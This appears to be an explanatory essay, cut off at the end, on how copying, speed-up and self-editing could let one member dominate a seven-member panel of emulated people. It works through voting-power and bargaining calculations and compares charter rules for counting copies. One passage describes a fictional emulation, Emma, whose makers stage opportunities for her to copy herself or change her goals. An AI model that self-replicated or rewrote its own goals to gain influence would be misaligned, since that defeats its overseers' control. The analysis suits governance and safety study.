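# Copying, speed-up and self-editing as sources of power in a panel of emulated people

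## What an emulated panel is and what keeps a human committee in balance

An emulated panel is a hypothetical governing body made up of a small, fixed group of people whose minds run as software and who discuss and decide together. It would require whole brain emulation, a proposed technology that would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run the result on a computer. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a complete fly brain. Emulation comes up in debates about AI safety because it might supply a lot of trusted human judgement, and a panel is one answer to whose judgement that should be.

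### Emulations, instances and lineages

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that does so by implementing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory trace itself or report that there was none.

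To build an emulation, researchers would record how neurons behave in living brains, then chemically preserve a brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image every section and trace each neuron through the stack. The scan destroys the brain and produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Modellers would then write equations for how each neuron responds, fit them to the recordings, and connect the model to a real or simulated body.

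Once a mind is a program, the word "person" is ambiguous, so more specific terms are useful. An instance is one running process of an emulated mind. A fork is the splitting of one instance into two, which share a past but diverge from then on. A lineage is all the instances descended from one original scan, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a clan in *The Age of Em* (2016). A saved state is a stored snapshot of a mind, from which an operator can start or restore an instance. A member is a person appointed to the panel, however many instances of that person are running. A seat is a right to vote that belongs to a lineage, not to any single instance. The host is whoever controls the hardware and software that run the panel. Members who do not want to rely on the host's claims may ask for attestation, a signed report from the hardware about which program it is running.

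### Why several people and not one

The simplest plan would be to scan one admirable person and give that emulation authority. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum essay that opposes the research, still grants the hope behind such a plan, that a true emulation could raise its own intelligence by self-modification and then somehow prevent AI from killing everyone. Everything then depends on who was scanned. If she is vain, or wrong about economics, or comes to enjoy command, her copies start out the same way, and a thousand of them checking her work would tend to miss the same mistakes she does. A human autocrat has to rely on officers who may refuse an order, but an emulated ruler's subordinates might not restrain her. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations than among us, partly because a leader could run faster than everyone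 else and put short-lived copies of herself in the posts that need most trust.

One conceivable remedy is to blend people. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation named Emma, whose makers set many of her parameters to averages over the brains of thousands of volunteers. In the story, this first produces a mind with hardly any coherence. Averaging might dilute any one volunteer's oddities, but it leaves a single mind with nobody to contradict it.

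A panel keeps the people separate. Members with different values and blind spots can question a plan, withhold consent, or expose a colleague who is seeking power for herself. This claim is modest, because people selected by the same authority may well share a flaw, and majorities are often wrong. It also depends on the members staying distinct from one another and roughly equal in what they can do, a condition that human committees meet almost without trying.

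### What biology does for a human committee

Committees have charters, chairs and minutes. Underneath those lie some protections that nobody ever had to write down.

A human member can attend only one meeting and hold one conversation at a time. If she wants a second voice on her side, she must persuade another person, who has interests of her own. An emulated member does not have these limits. Hanson writes that an existing emulation is easy to copy onto blank hardware, and that the copy begins with exactly the same memories and mental habits. A copy can be useful even without a vote. A helper copy is a non-voting instance that works for a member outside the meeting by reading, drafting or lobbying.

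Human members already have staff, and rich members have more, so some of the imbalance is old. But employees take years to train, and they quit, leak information and disagree, whereas a helper copy starts out with everything the member knows and wants. It is less clear how long the copy will keep wanting the same things. Hanson leaves open whether shared identity fades gradually or in jumps as copies grow apart.

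Human members also experience time at the same rate. Each has 168 hours between weekly meetings, including sleep. An emulation's speed factor is the number of simulated seconds of brain activity per second of ordinary time. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, is ordinary time multiplied by that factor. Between weekly meetings, a member experiences ten weeks at a speed factor of 10 and about nineteen years at 1,000. Colleagues at human speed cannot match that extra thinking time, however useful it is.

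Finally, people cannot rewrite their own minds at will. Habit, training and drugs change a person slowly and imprecisely, so colleagues can learn what she is like and expect her to be much the same next month. Self-editing means deliberately changing one's own emulated mind, either directly or by testing variants and keeping one. Software may at first weaken this limit less than the other two biological limits. Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that only a limited set of "tweaks" is useful.

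Still, trial and error can make some progress without understanding. Emma's makers adjust her parameters, test her, erase her memory of the test and adjust again, and they often roll her back to earlier, more productive states. A member with a saved state and spare hardware could do the same to herself: fork, alter the fork, see how it performs, and keep or delete it. The ability to copy therefore makes the ability to edit more powerful. The method is wasteful, however, and each discarded variant may be a person with a claim not to be discarded, which is close to Bradley and Saad's complaint about how Emma's makers treat her. The company in the story evidently sees the danger. It stages false opportunities for Emma to copy herself or change her goals to see whether she takes them, and it later instils in her an aversion to self-replication.

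### Seven members and a weekly vote

The example from here on is a panel of seven members, each from a different original scan. Each member holds one seat with one vote, a motion passes with a simple majority of four, and the panel meets once a week. At the start, every member runs as a single instance at a speed factor of 1. Suppose the panel must decide whether to lift a ban on some dangerous technology, and one member, Ada, badly wants it lifted.

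If every instance could vote, she could control the vote just by forking until her instances outnumbered everyone else. Assigning seats to lineages rather than instances prevents this in principle, provided the panel can tell which lineage an instance comes from.

Or she could leave the vote alone and try to influence the discussion and the agenda. Somebody decides which proposals come up, in what order, and with what wording and evidence, and members can only choose among the options in front of them. If Ada's helper copies have produced the only thorough report on the ban, the other six will probably argue within its terms. That may change the outcome even though each member still casts one vote.

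Members also bargain, mostly between meetings. They trade support on one item for support on another, and what each member gets depends on how she would fare if the talks failed and on whether the others believe her threats and promises. Several instances of Ada could hold private talks with all six colleagues at once. If she could edit away her willingness to compromise, and prove it, the others might have to give way or go without a deal.

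These are worth distinguishing because a rule can work for one and do nothing for another. For example, giving each lineage one vote does not limit the influence of a member who writes all the drafts.

*The Age of Em* assumes that copying an emulation needs only spare hardware, since its childhood and training don't have to be paid for again. It also assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, which Hanson thinks probably holds from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. Let *c* be the cost of running one instance at human speed for an hour of ordinary time. An instance running *s* times as fast costs about *c* × *s* per hour and lives *s* subjective hours in that hour, so a subjective hour costs about *c* at any speed. If Ada can afford ten instances at human speed, she can instead afford one at ten times human speed. Copies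 and speed aren't interchangeable for every purpose, but if only one of them were limited, she could spend the money on the other.

The argument starts from both assumptions. Hanson supposes that emulations are cheap to make and works out what standard economics and other sciences imply, so the proportionality is a reasoned guess about machines that do not exist.

### How far emulation has come

Progress on brain emulation so far has mostly been in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete connectomes exist for the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, while the largest piece of mouse or human brain reconstructed at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre. They also report that no experiment has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain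 emulation.

The best-known brain emulation claim of 2026 came in March from the startup Eon Systems. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body, which then produced several behaviours, and that it planned a mouse emulation within two years. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from its wiring map?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, gives a more cautious account. The brain model, the body and the wiring all came from earlier research, and Eon's contribution was to connect them in a loop. Nobody has measured how the motor neurons connect to the legs, so Eon's engineers designed and partly trained that link.

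Weeks later a group at the University of Washington showed why that join matters. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a small network trained on real fly walking, and the chimera walked with a lifelike gait even though it made no biological sense. Similarly, talking just like the person who was scanned would not prove that a panel member is an emulation of that person.

Better evidence that wiring matters came in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the wiring of a fly's 172,433 neurons without any training and used two fixed rules to link it to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in its arenas. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and sign of its connections, it reached 18 percent. But only seven of fifteen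 known pathways passed the tests the team had written down beforehand. In the unadjusted network, an odour also activated 68 percent of the cells in which flies form smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain also exist, though none reproduces a particular person's brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They inferred the large-scale wiring from MRI and drew the synapse strengths from a statistical distribution. They left out plasticity, the changes in synapses through which brains learn, and without it an emulated person could not remember last week's meeting. According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2024 model from Fudan University with the same number of neurons but fewer synapses ran at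 1/120 of real time. At that speed, simulating five minutes of brain activity takes ten hours.

Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that on optimistic assumptions the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, sets a twenty-year horizon for a functional digital twin of the human brain. Funding is already arriving. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and on doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

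Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, which may matter more for a panel than the date. Researchers will need to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage, so the result will not have any one person's memories and character. A generic emulation could fill a panel's seven seats only with copies of one template, which is the situation a panel is supposed to prevent. Emulating seven separate people is a further step, and nobody has a dated plan for it.

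Some doubt that the technology will arrive in time to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that emulation will almost certainly come after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Scanning a brain is slow physical work that even very capable AI could not finish in a few weeks. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of today's high-end AI chips and run at perhaps five times human speed at most, far below Hanson's million. The author also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system. If modellers got the brain's learning rules slightly wrong, the result might resemble the person after years on a drug, recognisable but with a changed personality.

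The argument from timing seems strong, and it fits what Schons says about dates. The hardware figures deserve less confidence because they rely on appendices that, according to the author's note, an AI model mostly wrote. The memo covers only whether emulations could reduce risk while general AI and then superintelligence first arrive, which is narrower than its title suggests. It leaves out any later role for them, such as in a long period of collective reflection about what humanity should do. The memo suggests that a panel would be a poor emergency measure. But a panel that took office decades later, or in a world that had agreed to halt AI development, as in Emma's story, would still face the problem of a member who can copy, speed up or edit herself.

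## How copying turns into votes and bargaining power

Suppose the panel's carelessly written charter gives every running instance a vote. Ada, who wants the ban lifted, forks until she is running *k* instances, while her six colleagues run one each. The meeting now has 6 + *k* voters, and a motion passes if more than half of them support it. Assume for the moment that Ada's instances always vote the same way.

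### From copies to voting power

With *k* instances, Ada has *k*/(6 + *k*) of the votes, so three instances give her three votes in nine, or 33 percent. Her power is greater than that share because her three instances always vote together, while her colleagues often split their six votes.

The Shapley-Shubik index is one standard way to measure the difference. In its model, voters join the supporters of a motion one at a time in random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival first gives the motion enough votes to pass, and a voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. Ada's instances arrive together, so the calculation treats them as one voter with *k* votes.

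A motion needs five of the nine votes to pass. Ada is pivotal if her three votes bring the total to five or more, which happens when two, three or four colleagues have joined before her. With fewer than two ahead of her, her votes are not enough, and with five or six, the motion has already passed. She is equally likely to have any number of colleagues ahead of her from zero to six, so she is pivotal in three of seven equally likely cases, and her index is 3/7, or 43 percent.

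More generally, let *q* be the number of votes a motion needs. Ada is pivotal when the number of colleagues ahead of her is from *q* − *k* to *q* − 1. This range contains *k* whole numbers, and under a simple majority they all lie between zero and six if *k* is at most seven. Her index is therefore *k*/7, so with seven instances she holds all the power.

The index is a special case of the Shapley value, a formula for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, which Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) set out in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*. For Ada, the formula runs over every possible group *S* of her colleagues and adds up

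|*S*|! (6 − |*S*|)! / 7! × [*v*(*S* with Ada) − *v*(*S*)],

where |*S*| is the size of the group and *v* is 1 if a group can pass a motion and 0 if it cannot. There are 6!/(|*S*|! (6 − |*S*|)!) groups of each size. Multiplying that by the first factor leaves 1/7 for each size at which Ada's votes make the difference, as before.

Another measure is how often Ada's votes would decide the result if each colleague voted by tossing a coin. With one instance, she decides it only when the others split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible patterns. With three instances, she decides it when two, three or four colleagues vote yes, which happens in 50 of the 64. Each colleague's chance of deciding the result falls from 20/64 to 10/64.

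| Ada's instances | Votes in the room | Her share of votes | Shapley-Shubik index | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14% | 14% | 20/64 (31%) |
| 2 | 8 | 25% | 29% | 35/64 (55%) |
| 3 | 9 | 33% | 43% | 50/64 (78%) |
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 57% | 56/64 (88%) |
| 5 | 11 | 45% | 71% | 62/64 (97%) |
| 6 | 12 | 50% | 86% | 63/64 (98%) |
| 7 | 13 | 54% | 100% | 64/64 (100%) |

The last two columns differ because they rest on different assumptions about the colleagues. Under the index, one supporter is as likely as three, whereas coin tosses make a near-even split more likely, which is where a few extra votes count most. Neither measure uses the colleagues' actual views. If Ada knows those views, she can work out how many instances she needs. With *a* colleagues on her side, she wins once *k* exceeds 6 − 2*a*, so each colleague she persuades reduces the number she needs by two.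 With two allies, for example, she needs only three instances.

Those instances would be cheap because they would need to run only while the panel votes. Her colleagues could fork too. If all seven ran the same number of instances, they would have the same relative power as before but would be paying more to keep it. If they could not all afford this, whoever could pay for the most hardware would control the panel.

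### Changing the number of votes needed

The wording of the voting threshold makes a large difference. The original panel passed motions with four votes. If the charter sets the threshold at "four votes" and nobody updates it as the panel grows, Ada needs only four instances of herself to pass any motion.

Requiring at least two-thirds of the votes, rather than a simple majority, makes it harder for a member to pass a motion by copying herself but easier to block one. Ada would need 12 instances out of 18 to pass a motion alone, compared with 7 out of 13 under a simple majority. She could block a motion alone with four instances, because it would need seven of the ten votes and her colleagues have only six. Under a simple majority, she would need six instances to block a motion alone by forcing a tie.

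Which of these thresholds matters depends on whether the ban continues or lapses if the panel does nothing. If it continues, a two-thirds rule makes it harder for Ada to end the ban. If it lapses, the same rule lets her end the ban by blocking its renewal with four instances.

Under unanimity, copying doesn't increase a member's voting power. Each member already has a veto, and Ada is pivotal only when all six colleagues are ahead of her, so her index stays at 1/7 however many instances she runs. Copying could even hurt her, because every extra instance is one more person who might refuse. The usual objection to unanimity also applies, since each of the other six has the same power to stop everything.

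### What happens to the panel's judgement

Copying also weakens one of the reasons for having a panel. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century, says that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is more reliable than any one of them, and larger groups do better still. Suppose the panel is deciding a question of fact, such as whether the banned technology can be contained, and each member has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least four of seven are right is the sum

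35(0.6)⁴(0.4)³ + 21(0.6)⁵(0.4)² + 7(0.6)⁶(0.4) + (0.6)⁷,

which is about 71 percent.

If Ada now runs three instances that all share her opinion, the panel is right about 67 percent of the time, and with five it is right 62 percent of the time. With seven, she has a majority of the thirteen votes and decides every question herself, so accuracy falls to her own 60 percent. The extra voters add no independent judgement, although they may appear to. Thirteen independent people of the same ability would have been right about 77 percent of the time.

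The calculation assumes that all members are equally accurate. If Ada were right 80 percent of the time and her colleagues 60 percent, the ordinary seven-member panel would be right about 77 percent of the time, so letting her decide would be slightly better. But her colleagues would have to know that she was more accurate, and her own word would be weak evidence if she had packed the meeting with copies of herself. The calculation also treats the seven original members as independent, which is optimistic because they read the same reports and listen to one another. Without that independence, the panel would be less accurate to begin with, so it would lose less accuracy if one member's copies took over the vote.

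The theorem also assumes that all the voters want the right answer. A member who badly wants a particular outcome may not vote for what she thinks is true, and her extra votes can then do more damage than these percentages suggest.

### Bargaining as one party or as several

Much of a panel's business involves dividing things, such as a budget, processor time or appointments. If everyone must agree before anything is divided, the standard answer is John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains. If seven members have the same tastes and would all get nothing without a deal, each receives 1/7.

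If Ada's three instances bargain as separate parties, the product has nine factors, each party receives 1/9, and Ada's lineage collects 1/3. This is surprising after the result for unanimous voting, since bargaining also requires everyone to agree. Copies do not strengthen Ada's veto, but they may increase the share her lineage gets in return for agreeing, if her colleagues accept that each instance is owed an equal share.

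Since the 1970s, bargaining theorists have argued over a puzzle closely related to copying. Someone can do worse bargaining as a member of a group than bargaining alone, even though people usually expect joining forces to make them stronger. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) traces the puzzle to a 1977 book by the economist John Harsanyi. If three people are splitting a sum equally and two of them merge into one party, their joint share drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Copying has the reverse effect. If one of two parties copies itself and the copy counts as a separate party, their joint share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

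In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai considers a less symmetrical case in which one player values money in proportion to the amount and the other two value it by its square root. Each extra unit is worth less to those two than the last, so they bargain more cautiously. Nash's solution gives the first player 1/2 and the cautious players 1/4 each. If one agent with the same cautious tastes represents them both, their joint share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The merger removes one cautious player's utility from the product that Nash's solution maximizes, so the first player's preferences carry more weight.

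Vidal-Puga adopts Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. In his model, a right to talk is a chance to make the proposal that others must accept or reject. In one three-player example with private information, joining forces lowers each of two players' expected payoff from 109/96 to 108/96 when every group is equally likely to propose. When a group's chance of proposing is proportional to its size, joining forces instead raises the payoff to 112/96, and the paradox disappears. This suggests that treating a lineage as one party on the panel would not be enough if the chair still called on speakers in proportion to the number of instances in the room.

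Another reply, which Imai recalls from earlier work with Naoki Watanabe, is that a group need not send a single representative. If its members keep bargaining individually and share the proceeds, the paradox disappears, at least when everyone values money in proportion to the amount. When players are cautious, forming a group can even help them. The pair in Imai's example can raise their joint share from 1/2 to 2/3 by signing a contract that makes one of them bargain as if she were not cautious. An emulated member might get the same effect by editing herself.

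The paradox has practical consequences for human groups. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, model two types of worker who can form one joint union or two separate ones. At least one type does better by staying separate, and in some cases both do. But these workers were already different people, each with their own labour to withhold. A second instance of Ada adds nothing to withhold unless the rules require its consent or it controls something the others need.

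Some defensible rules also ignore the number of members in each group. The solution that Bergantiños and colleagues study gives each group an equal share, then divides that share among its members. With seven lineages, Ada's three instances would receive 1/7 together, or 1/21 each. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five earlier solutions coincide with this one in pure bargaining problems, where there is no gain unless everyone agrees.

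Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of solutions between these extremes. In each, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant α, which is zero or more. If α is zero, Ada gets 1/7 however often she forks. With three instances, she gets 1/3 if α is one and about 22 percent if α is one-half. The panel cannot settle the value of α by mathematics alone. Much depends on whether a fork creates a new person with a fair claim of her own or only another channel for the existing one.

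A group's bargaining power may depend more on its internal rules than on its size. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups dividing a fixed sum, where each group must approve the deal by a supermajority of its members. In their model, a group's total share rises with the supermajority required, regardless of the group's size, presumably because a group that is harder to satisfy gets better offers. Copies who all want the same thing would gain little from such a rule, since an offer that satisfied one of them would satisfy the rest.

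In all of these models, everyone bargains over a single pie. Ada might do better with private deals. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, study cable companies that negotiate with broadcasters in separate local markets, and find that two companies can gain by merging. One reason is that the merged company takes the outcome of its other negotiation as given, so it would still have something after a breakdown and can bargain more boldly. Another is that its members share the risk of a breakdown. If Ada's instances each negotiated with a different colleague, they might gain both advantages. The lineage would then prefer to count as several parties in the full meeting and act as one party everywhere else.

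### Whether copies stay united

If Ada's three instances voted independently, each would have a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/9. Together they would have 33 percent of the power, the same as their share of the votes. The other ten percentage points in the table come entirely from voting together, so they last only as long as the copies keep agreeing. An independent instance among nine voters would be decisive in 70 of the 256 equally likely patterns of the other eight votes, or 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the three voting together.

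Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of an emulated person could be kept in agreement indefinitely. Copies of a saved state all start with the same loyalties, so an operator can come to understand those loyalties well by putting some copies through psychological tests and staged situations and by inspecting their software. Experience might change a copy's values, so each copy agrees to be deleted after a short period of work, and a fresh one from the same saved state takes over. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups, and he imagines one staffing an entire bureaucracy, army and police force with copies whose loyalties never change.

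The plan needs people who would accept deletion, and Shulman thinks some would. He cites a 2009 survey about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. As he notes, the question covers only a person's successors, not copies who exist alongside her. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them care about each other. If she expects to become two people and values both equally, she will do best if each values the other as much as herself.

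A panel could find such a group hard to deter. Shulman describes two powers that could each destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90 percent of their own population to retaliation. Individuals who fear death would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved states. For the same reason, a threat to delete Ada's extra instances might not deter a lineage that already planned to delete them.

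Hanson disagreed with Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a lineage that keeps replacing its copies from a single saved state wastes their experience and gives up much of its capacity to innovate. Finding and removing differences in values could also take a lot of resources. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the same benefits with fewer resources, especially since copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist.

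Hanson mainly argued against the claim that superorganisms would grow until one or a few of them ran the world. He conceded that copies of one intensely trained emulation would agree on values more easily and so could coordinate "a bit better". Even that is a concern for a panel, where Ada needs only three or seven copies to agree on one vote. She can attend the whole discussion as a single instance, decide, fork just before the vote and delete the copies afterwards. The copies would have only minutes to diverge and no separate experience to lose. Hanson's alternative to shared values, an enforceable agreement made before the fork, might also work for her, because the copies could then be held to voting as instructed even if their values differed.

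Shared values can also divide copies. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that copies who all believe the individual comes first would make a poor superorganism. If Ada is ambitious, each of her instances wants high office for Ada, but once they have forked, each may take "Ada" to mean only herself.

Hanson had discussed divergence earlier, in an email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). They argued mainly about how to count the poor in a world of cheap emulations, where a lineage with a vast number of badly paid copies might count as one rich person or many poor ones. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they would diverge quickly, though he warned against being very confident about it. Hughes agreed but thought it depended on how far the copies remained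 extensions of their "parent", since tightly networked copies might never develop separate identities. He raised the idea of a legislature with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies, and said he found the prospect troubling.

Yet Hanson, in an example he used against Hughes, presumed that copies would be loyal enough not to complain. Suppose the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year for emulations, while the hardware to run one costs $1. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers could pay $1,000,000 in wages, or he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000.

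His two positions are compatible, because copies can differ enough to be separate people and still share an interest in keeping a secret or winning a vote. This is awkward for the panel, because evidence that Ada's instances had diverged would support their claim to separate votes without showing that they would vote independently. After a year apart, two of her instances might have different friends and tastes, and both might still want the ban lifted.

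Copies might also find ways to undo their differences. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss connecting minds directly so that each can draw on what the others know. They suggest that minds could also use such links to prove to one another that they are fully committed to a common goal, and so overcome the temptation to leave the work to others. Such links would answer Hanson's objection that copies cannot pool what they learn, but the idea is speculative, and Sotala and Valpola admit that they skip many details that only experiments could settle. The links could also join members of different lineages, and the panel might then lose an independent judgement even though nobody had forked.

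Without such links, a lineage would probably be least reliable in long negotiations. An instance of Ada that spends six months working with one colleague hears that colleague's arguments, owes her favours and may come to like her. The instance also knows that she is one of several Adas and that the others may not need her for much longer. A colleague might win her over by offering her a permanent place of her own, an offer that would be of no use to a copy that will exist for only ten minutes.

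## Rules for limiting copies and counting their votes

Quarrels among Ada's instances may eventually weaken her lineage, but the panel votes every week and cannot rely on that. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate the making of such minds or modify the principle of one person, one vote. Similarly, the panel can either stop Ada from running extra instances or let her run them and change how it counts their votes.

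A voting system that made extra votes useless would avoid the choice, but the options are limited. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) calls a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting duplicate votes, and strongly false-name-proof if nobody gains even by casting several different ones. According to the paper, when voters may rank the options in any order, the only strongly false-name-proof rules are those that give the same outcome whatever the votes are. Impossibility results of this kind need at least three options. On a single yes-or-no motion, requiring unanimity makes extra votes useless, as it did for Ada earlier, but it gives every member a veto. Otherwise the panel has to know which votes come from the same person.

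Online communities already face this problem in the form of Sybil attacks, in which an attacker runs many false identities to gain influence. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes admitting only natural persons, with one vote each, and excluding all non-human digital entities. A panel of emulated people can't use that test because all its members are software.

Most of the rules below came up in 2013, when Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote *Ideas wanted*, a post asking LessWrong readers which features of democracy could survive among people who can be copied. The replies are brief and informal, and some contributors doubted that democracy was worth saving. The contributors were thinking about states with millions of voters, so some of their ideas work quite differently in a panel of seven.

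### A ban or a cap on copies

The simplest rule allows each member one running instance. Saved states would still be allowed as backups, but nobody could start one while the member was running. One commenter on Armstrong's post favoured this rule for everyone, because unrestricted copying might end with all available matter turned into copies of one self-admiring person.

If the ban on copying holds, Ada cannot use copies to gain extra votes, negotiate with several colleagues at once or draft reports. The panel also loses any honest work the copies might have done. Another contributor called a world without the freedom to copy oneself "a hell", though seven volunteers who knew the terms in advance would have less reason to object.

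A cap on copies is a milder rule. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They argue that societies would soon restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits under a quota or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Either rule might protect a welfare budget, but neither does much to protect a vote. If each instance votes and the cap is two, Ada can still raise her power index from 14 to 29 percent while her colleagues run one instance each. A bond would in effect let members buy extra votes, which would favor the richest member.

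Both rules also create a class of illegal people. One of Armstrong's contributors argued that giving full rights to any copy would give the government a strong motive to hunt down unlicensed copying, creating a brutally repressed underworld, while withholding those rights would leave a huge majority without votes. The contributor compared enforcement to copyright law applied to sentient beings. The numbers would be much smaller on the panel, but somebody would still have to decide what happens to an unlicensed copy of Ada, and might not be able to find her on the hardware.

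One proposed deterrent was to transfer all of a person's rights, including property and titles, to any illegal copy they made. Others in the thread objected that before the fork, Ada has no particular reason to care which of the two later instances keeps her rights, since both will remember being her. On the panel the penalty would be even weaker, because her seat would pass to someone who also wants the ban on the dangerous technology lifted. Declaring the seat vacant and letting the appointing authority fill it from another lineage would work better. But then a rival who got hold of Ada's saved state could start it secretly, report it and have her expelled, so the panel would need evidence of who started the copy as well as proof that it existed.

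The panel could also assume that some copies will slip through and set its voting threshold accordingly. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes how Shahaf and colleagues analysed electorates that contain fake voters. They treat the status quo as the safe outcome and require a supermajority large enough to prevent fake voters from forcing a change that genuine voters oppose. They found that genuine voters can still make changes that the fake voters oppose, as long as fakes are no more than a third of the electorate.

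Suppose three undetected copies join the panel's seven real members, and a change needs seven of the ten votes. At least four of its supporters must then be real members, which is a majority of the seven, and the real members can still pass a change without any copy's vote if they all agree. With four undetected copies, guaranteeing that majority would require eight votes, so the seven real members could not pass a change on their own.

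Ada, however, is a real member, so three hidden copies give her four votes in ten, enough to block any change by herself. With two copies she has three votes in nine, and her six colleagues can reach the six votes needed for a change only if they all agree. The supermajority rule can therefore withstand about two hidden copies of a hostile member. It also protects only the status quo, so it doesn't help if the ban lapses without a renewal.

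### One seat per lineage

Instead of limiting copies, the panel can give each lineage one vote. Its charter would list seven lineages, and Ada's index would stay at one-seventh however many instances she runs.

The charter's drafters would have to decide when a lineage begins. The definition used so far starts a lineage at a scan, which works as long as scanning destroys the brain. If a later method left the brain intact, someone could have herself scanned at 30 and again at 50 and claim two seats. Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on ethics and AI alignment, avoids this by tying the vote to the original biological person. An emulation whose scan destroyed the brain inherits that person's vote and rights. If the original survives, she and all her emulated copies share one vote.

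Dearnaley wants each biological person and all their copies to share one vote in society at large, and argues that only this rule fits the human sense of fairness, which developed among people who could not be copied. That may overstate the case, since people might also find it unfair to give a thinking adult a hundredth of a vote. The practical argument is stronger, because the number of biological people changes slowly and nobody can raise it by renting hardware. On the panel, though, a surviving original complicates the rule, because she lives at human speed, attends no meetings, and is open to threats and bribes that do not work on software. A charter could reasonably restrict the seat to the emulation that the authority appointed.

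Dearnaley also leaves open how the copies should assign or split the vote they share. Suppose Ada has three instances, and two want the ban lifted while the third has changed her mind. If a majority of instances decides the seat's vote, the dissenter can fork twice and win three to two, after which the others can fork again. Instances can therefore still gain influence by copying themselves within the lineage, which affects the panel less but may matter a great deal to the Adas. If the seat abstains unless its instances are unanimous, a colleague can block its vote by winning over one of them.

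Naming a single voter avoids both problems. The lineage registers one instance as the holder of its seat, and the other instances have no formal say. This is probably the easiest version to run, but it makes the holder a single target for pressure and requires a way to prove that she is the registered instance.

Merging is harder to handle. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss AI systems that might one day count as persons, and argue that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are easy to count. They find it hard to see a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can duplicate itself at will and merge with its duplicates or with other systems. A lineage rule avoids half of this difficulty because it counts origins rather than persons, so if two instances of Ada merge, the merged instance still descends from one original.

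If Ada merges with her colleague Ben, the new mind descends from two people. If it kept both votes, it would cast two of the panel's seven votes as a block. Its Shapley-Shubik index of voting power would be 1/3, compared with a total of 2/7 for Ada and Ben separately, so merging would increase their power. If it had only one vote, their share of the power would fall from 2/7 to 1/6, but the panel would have six votes and could tie. The one-vote rule still seems better, because the panel exists to keep several people's judgements separate and should not reward members for combining them.

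### Dividing a vote among copies

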